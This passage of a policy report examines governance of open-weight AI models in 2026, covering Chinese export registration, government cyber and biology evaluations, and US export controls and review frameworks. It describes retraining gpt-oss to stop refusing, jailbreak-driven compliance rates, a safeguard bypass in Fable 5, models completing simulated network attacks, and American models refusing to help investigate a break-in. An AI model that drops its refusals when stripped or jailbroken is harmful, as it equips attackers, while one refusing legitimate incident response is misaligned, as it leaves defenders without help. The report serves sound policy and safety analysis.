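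Webster then considers what might change officials' minds. Dissidents using open models are unlikely to, since the state already monitors online speech closely and the largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks are a more plausible cause. A Chinese model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model, could endanger Chinese systems too, and a disaster traced to it would hurt China's reputation. But an attacker would also need skill and computing power, so a better model alone might not alarm Beijing. A demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen might alarm officials, although they could respond by requiring developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals.

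Chinese officials also have some time to watch for dangers. According to Webster, leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind the best American ones, and Chinese experts told him that American companies would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. The NTIA hoped to get this early warning from closed models, and it depends on open models staying behind them.

Companies may also withhold their models' weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, a decision Webster attributes mainly to the company's large cloud business. Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

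### Registration before release

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. From that day until the final list comes into force, companies must register on a Commerce Ministry system before they export a listed technology. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November.

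The ministry explained the scheme in answers to reporters, which the state broadcaster 央视新闻 transcribed in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Registration is meant to show the ministry what companies want to export and to guard against potential risks. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. The duty to register covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and the copyright licence on a published model does this.

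MiniMax, a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, told the stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several models with the Ministry of Commerce, including some not yet released (第一财经, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). DeepSeek had also registered, according to a state media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). Both companies finished within a week of the announcement. China therefore has a notice rule that covers open weights before publication, though officials had little time that week to test the models.

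The draft list sets out which models would be restricted. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives three criteria from its annex, any one of which is enough:

- the developer trained the model with at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure matches California's threshold. The second could cover models that neither California's threshold nor the EU's presumption covers. For example, training a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU threshold and equal to about 6 per cent of California's.

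The third criterion measures ability more directly, but it is hard to apply to open weights. Testers had time to rank Kimi K3 because it was in use for 11 days before Moonshot posted the weights. A model whose weights were published on the day it was announced would have no public ranking at the time of export. The ability needed to meet the criterion also rises as the best models improve, as it does under the EU's standard for the most capable models.

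Once the list is final, the treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reaches users abroad.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence |
| Model already published | Outside the controls |

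The ministry says that exporters with an automatic licence could essentially go ahead as soon as they applied. In practice this would be close to notice without a standstill, but it would legally still be a licence, and officials could slow or stop releases by making approval less automatic. Opponents of notice rules fear this step from notice to permission, although in this case the licence did not develop from the registry, since the ministries announced both stages on the same day.

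The proposed bans may matter more for open release than the automatic licence. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A capable general-purpose model may be able to do both. If officials classed it as prohibited technology, its developer could not publish it abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the proposal does not mention GLM-5.3, which has drawn attention for its skill at exploiting software flaws.

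The draft is almost the reverse of the American export rule of January 2025, which controlled closed weights and exempted published ones. China would leave hosted access unrestricted but require a licence for the weights themselves. This would suit a government worried about losing control of the technology, and it would also protect Chinese companies' income from hosted models. The ministry presented the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

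### Countries that build on Chinese models

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that October, described the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models, with consequences for other countries' AI sovereignty. Sovereignty here means a government's ability to run and adapt AI without depending on a foreign supplier. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that an index by Vivek Chilukuri, Ruby Scanlon and a colleague covers 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, 50 of them to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and four combine this with training from scratch.

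That is more than half of the 40, but some of these projects build on American models. Sharma (2026) observes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that developers of the leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately use both Chinese and American ones. Sharma compares China's open models to the cheap telecoms equipment Huawei once sold to developing countries. The comparison is weak for the model file itself, because a country that has downloaded it can keep it on its own machines whatever Beijing decides later. Sharma thinks the dependence comes from needing the next release, and the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that come with a family of models.

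If a health ministry adapts a Chinese open-weight model to its national language in 2026 and China stops such releases in 2027, the ministry's system will keep working but gradually fall behind. The ministry could switch to an American or European open model, but it would have to repeat the adaptation and the tests. It could also pay for a Chinese model through an API, which the draft does not restrict, but it would then send patients' data to a foreign company. Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, since a ministry can still retrain on an American model within months. It would deepen if tools worked only with Chinese models and staff were trained only on them.

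The ministries have promised easier exports for capacity-building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Easier exports help members when a model is transferred privately, but offer them little benefit when anyone, including rivals, can download it. A government that wanted to use access as a reward would therefore have some reason to prefer closed weights.

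### Notice rules and foreign developers

China's dominance in open models also limits what other governments can achieve with notice rules. Suppose Canada required thirty days' notice before anyone published a high-risk open-weight model. A company in Hangzhou with no Canadian office or customers could ignore the rule and post its model on a Chinese site, where anyone, including Canadians, could download it within minutes. Canada could fine the company but would struggle to collect. Canadian developers would still have to wait thirty days, and Canadian officials would have no advance notice of many of the strongest releases.

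Chinese registration does not fill this gap, because the information goes to the Chinese government. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Either government could use the channel to warn the other of a dangerous release, but only if it chose to share what its developers had reported.

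Supporters of notice rules can answer that most large developers have foreign business to lose. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's income from paid API access has tripled since the release. A government could make notice a condition of selling that access, supplying public bodies or offering the model on a commercial cloud. When a developer has excluded the EU, the EU already places duties on companies that build the model into a product for Europeans. A company earning money in a market would lose much less by filling in a form than by leaving. It would find a thirty-day standstill harder to accept, since a model may lead its rivals for only a few months.

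Every restriction on Chinese models that the US Congress has enacted so far works through government purchasing, according to Sharma, who doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. In 2026 the Trump administration also considered sanctions and liability for American hosts. China's 2023 measures instead let the authorities block a foreign provider's service if it breaks the rules, which can work against a website but not against a downloaded file.

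All these methods depend on the developer having something to sell. They can lead a company to give notice and can keep a model out of hospitals and government offices, but they do not stop a criminal from downloading it. A university laboratory or an anonymous group with no sales abroad would have little reason to comply.

Some Chinese developers already give informal warning by offering a model as a service before they publish the weights. Moonshot waited 11 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3, and Z.AI waited two weeks for GLM-5.3. During that time a foreign government can test the hosted model without anyone's permission, but it cannot yet fine-tune the weights to learn what an attacker could do with a modified version.

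## 2025 and 2026: what tests of open-weight models found

A notice rule for high-risk models works only if somebody can identify those models. Since 2025, developers, researchers, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) have published tests that help identify them. Most of the tests concern cyberattacks, and few measure what a model can do after someone has retrained it to cause harm.

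### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI's staff first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which only slightly reduced its general ability, and then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

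One of the biology tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A regulator who saw only the first score would have thought the model harmless. On another test, of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model did worse than experts even after extra training in this skill.

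OpenAI also compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology when it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model.

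Retraining helped much less with hacking. The staff trained the model on 264 security puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching source code in private, but would risk discovery on a live system.

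According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after retraining.

OpenAI designed and ran the study and judged the result, for a model it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better tools or more data might have improved the model's performance further. But they compared a retrained gpt-oss with ordinary versions of competing open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much the release added. They judged the marginal risk small, but warned that a series of such releases could still bring open models to the High level.

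### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Since retraining can undo refusals, a developer might instead try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, which added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

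The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biology related to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred.

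That result is strong compared with earlier safeguards, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Reaching the EU's one-third threshold for altered models would take about 600 times as much computation as the attack used. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who could do this much could cheaply do more. They think good data would be harder to get, because the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

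Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. The models were small and weak by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering may not suit hacking either, because hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

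OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. The two results are compatible because a model can still learn a good deal from half the data. Under a notice rule, a developer that reports filtering its data should therefore also report what it removed and how it checked the effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers they looked at who mentioned filtering had given these details.

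### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first round, from September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common method of getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

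Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", so CAISI was not testing in a politically neutral setting. The 94 per cent figure also matters less for open weights than it seems, because it measures how easily someone can talk a model out of refusing, and people who can retrain their own copy do not need to do that.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40 per cent on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, behind gpt-oss at 49.5 per cent and the closed GPT-5 at 73.5 per cent. On CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, Kimi scored 50.5 per cent and gpt-oss 42.2 per cent. A rule that relied on only one of these benchmarks would therefore have ranked Kimi and gpt-oss in a different order depending on which one it used.

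CAISI therefore combines benchmarks using a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. For a model of ability θ and a task of difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A statistical program finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solved half the tasks at a given level of difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of them.

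V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some non-public ones, which developers could not easily have trained on. DeepSeek was advertising its model and had reason to choose flattering tests. A developer hoping to stay below a legal danger threshold would have reason to choose tests that understate its model's capabilities. Officials relying on those scores could then underestimate the model's danger, which is riskier than overestimating it.

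CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It refused none of ten tasks that stated no hostile purpose but asked for working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI did not test versions with the safeguards removed.

CAISI measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions, but not whether the answers were right. Published tests therefore provide much less evidence about how dangerous the newest open models are in biology than in cybersecurity.

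### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. For each open model, it looked for the closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from problems for a technically trained beginner to ones for someone with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

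The upper figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take an expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated attack, where it didn't get as far as a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best even when it was new.

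AISI gave the network result less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Other estimates are similar. In June, the senior AISI official Andrew Strait thought open models might be five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate the position of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier given a range of four to eight months for general ability, based on outside data.

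| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Some testers found almost no gap between open-weight models and leading American ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) said that in August Z.AI reported a score of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.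 Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on a general index run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

The different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and Z.AI itself reported that GLM-5.3 was behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at turning flaws into working exploits. An open model may therefore match the best closed models at one stage but trail them by months over a whole attack.

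Price also affects how much the gap matters. AISI calculated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, but repetition will not help with a step the model can never complete.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot posted the model's weights.

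They found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the best closed models managed on about 20 of the flaws. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

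However, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small and poorly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in. Their simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no human defenders and a deliberately planted route through it. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. The security firm Irregular later tested a copy that it ran itself and found K3 particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

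Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computation spent on the later stages of training, and promises to release the weights by 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with better defences. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

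Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attacks on one of these networks, while Mythos 5 completed two. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

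These results came even though Moonshot had tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. The reduction may have worked despite these results, since attacking a network also requires many other skills. But further training might restore that ability, and AISI tested the model only as Moonshot had released it.

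K3.1 Pro also shows how much a model can improve after its weights are public. It shares a base with K3, and anyone with enough money and skill could also have trained the published K3 weights further. Few attackers could match Moonshot's resources, but a hostile government might. This supports Tse and colleagues' argument for judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it. The institutes' July tests of K3 could not measure that.

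### How quickly results date

In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's study could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Eleven months later, a model that anyone could soon download completed a 32-step attack in AISI's network. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's finding clearly did not show what open models would be able to do by the following summer.

AISI tracks this progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months. At the faster rate, the best closed models can complete tasks nearly six times as long after a year. With a lag of four to seven months, open models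 can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best closed models can.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. After several models had completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy that has stronger security and no planted route. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed it. By then OpenAI's latest models had solved it in every completed run, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December. If a developer's notice cited a result from The Last Ones, officials would learn little from it about how the developer's model compared with OpenAI's.

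### The lag as a warning period

Mythos 5 gave the kind of early warning the NTIA had hoped to get from closed models. It appeared in June 2026, and people could download a model of similar ability in November, so defenders had about five months to fix software and improve their monitoring. In December, AISI thought the gap had broadly held since July.

The lag is less useful for deciding what to do about a particular release, because it indicates roughly when an ability will become freely available but not which developer will publish it or on what day. A notice could provide the developer's name and the date. The lag measured on cyber tasks is also not a reliable guide to biology, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

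Testing takes time too. CAISI published its results 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2 and 36 days after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro 46 days after the hosted launch. Officials may have known the main findings earlier, but of these models only K3 had public government results before its weights were available. The institutes had used Moonshot's 11-day wait to do a preliminary assessment, which did not include any retraining.

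### How much risk does a release add?

Researchers disagree about this partly because they compare new models with different things. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss mainly with open models that were already available, and found that it added little. AISI compares open models with closed ones, whose developers can monitor and block users. By that standard, K3.1 Pro added a good deal, because it made the abilities of a restricted model available without the restrictions.

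In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already caught up so far that further debate about access to Anthropic's closed Mythos model was pointless. The institutes' tests suggest he was too early. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cyber tasks that month, scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. By December his argument was stronger for Mythos 5, but not for the newest closed models.

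Defenders use the same models as attackers, so higher test scores do not necessarily lead to more harm. Axios reported in August that Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had refused to help. The same week, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. To determine how much the open models helped, investigators would need to know what the attackers could have done with closed models or ordinary hacking tools.

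## June to September 2026: voluntary review in Washington and the exemption for open models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before release. Ten days later his Commerce Department used export law, which led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer. In August the White House settled the terms of the review and left out open-weight models. The government would therefore invite developers to submit powerful hosted models for testing, but not equally capable models they were about to publish for anyone to download.

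### The order of 2 June

Politico published a leaked draft of the order on 22 May. The White House invited leading AI executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the leaked draft.

Much of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending government and private computers. Section 3, on new models, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

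Testing a model's abilities avoids some weaknesses of a compute threshold. A distilled or unusually efficient model would qualify if it were good enough at hacking. But the tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. Developers also cannot tell from public information whether a model is covered, though the order lets them ask the government while the model is still under development. Keeping the tests secret makes it hard for developers to train on the questions, as with CAISI's non-public benchmarks.

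Under the order, a developer with a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date on which the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The law firm McDermott also counts the 30 days back from this date in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Press accounts, such as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), usually count them back from the model's release, which is later.

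Suppose a developer plans to give its partners access on 1 September and to launch the model publicly on 1 October. Under the order's wording, the government could have the model from 2 August. If the period were counted back from the public launch instead, the government would get the model on 1 September, the same day as the partners. For a developer that posts the weights without a partner stage, both counts would probably give the same date.

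A developer may offer up to thirty days or none. The order does not make anyone wait for test results, so it creates no standstill period. It also states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The word "publication" plainly covers open weights. But the clause restricts only what officials may do under section 3 and does not change the government's powers under other laws.

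Section 3 does not distinguish between open and closed models, so a developer of open-weight models could have used the process as the order described it. The August framework later added the exemption for open models.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse resembles the coordinator that the 2024 plan for disclosing dual-use capabilities called for. A fix protects against every attacker, including one running a downloaded model, whether or not anyone reviewed that model. The clearinghouse would be more useful if it knew when a capable open-weight model was coming, but the order doesn't require anyone to tell it.

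### Export licences for Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

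The letter followed a warning from Amazon, a competitor. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Anthropic responded that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months.

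The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Customers regained access the next day.

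The department's legal argument was new in two respects. Mayer Brown could find no earlier instance of Commerce controlling an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code. The department also treated remote use of a hosted model as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic got its models back before any court settled the question.

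The episode also made voluntary requests harder to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the administration extending its restrictions to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had good reason to agree, having seen a competitor lose its two best models two weeks earlier.

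Officials learned of the weakness in Fable 5 after its launch, but the licence order still prevented anyone from using the model while the order was in force. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could not have stopped people who had already downloaded them from running the model.

### Published weights and export law

The export regulations apply only to items that are "subject to" them, and information or software that anyone can obtain without restriction normally is not. Export officials decide whether a particular foreign customer may have an item, so they have nothing to decide once everyone can have it. Commerce followed this principle when it exempted published weights from item 4E091, its control on advanced models. The practical reason, according to Reddie, is that nobody can contain a model's worldwide distribution after publication. Sherman (2026) points out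 in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that even when the law applies, controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models at the right chokepoints. The clearest one is before publication, when an American developer's weights are still private. The department could in principle send that developer a letter like Anthropic's. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security would publish the technical features that cause concern and control models with those features under a temporary category. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence to share the weights abroad.

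If weights count as speech, either method would be a prior restraint on publication, the problem that the *Bernstein* panel addressed. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately and had no fixed end date, so it would be a poor template for one. The department would also have to know that a release was coming. It found out about Fable 5 from Amazon, after the model was already in use.

After a model's weights are published, the government can still restrict the hardware and services that people need to run a large model, but these controls are slower and less certain. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip restrictions did not hold China back and may have pushed its companies to build cheaper, open alternatives. Their evidence is that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the restrictions were in force, though it might have narrowed faster without them.

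Graylin and Rosenwasser also think the licence order drove customers towards open models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's letter and advertised it as available across borders. Z.AI must have trained the model well before then, so the letter can only have influenced the timing and the advertising. Chinese open-weight models already had roughly 61 per cent of the usage among top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, up from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024. Most of that growth must have come before the order. Still, customers had learned that Washington could cut off their access to a hosted American model overnight, but not to a model stored on their own machines.

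### Threats against Chinese models and the industry letter

During the summer, some officials suggested that the administration would soon restrict Chinese open models. They accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Proposals included export controls and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", as Lawfare reported in September.

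On 24 July more than 230 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They opposed a ban all the same, for the following reasons:

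- defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use;
- outside researchers can examine an open model and find its weaknesses;
- relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure;
- customers can keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

The signatories wanted governments to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms" and to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully. For open weights, evidence of harm may come too late to be useful, so the NTIA had proposed watching closed models for early signs of danger.

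The argument that open weights help defenders has some support. Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. But installing fixes takes time, so defenders gain most from open weights if they also get a warning. The signatories did not discuss advance notice, and someone could agree with every reason in their letter and still accept a duty to notify the government two months before a release.

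The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position at odds with open-model advocates. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI still signed the letter, which is easier to understand if it wanted closer scrutiny of open models but not a ban.

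### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, and officials briefed companies on it the next day. The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed, performs at the state of the art and poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. Open models are therefore exempt, and under another clause the framework cannot be read as restricting those already released. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies. The definition Axios reported would also exempt Chinese open models, although few people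 expected Chinese companies to volunteer for review.

Axios' sources described several other terms:

- the government stores the models in high-security environments and logs who uses them;
- employees have limited access to a model during the 30-day review;
- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, without a single agency in charge.

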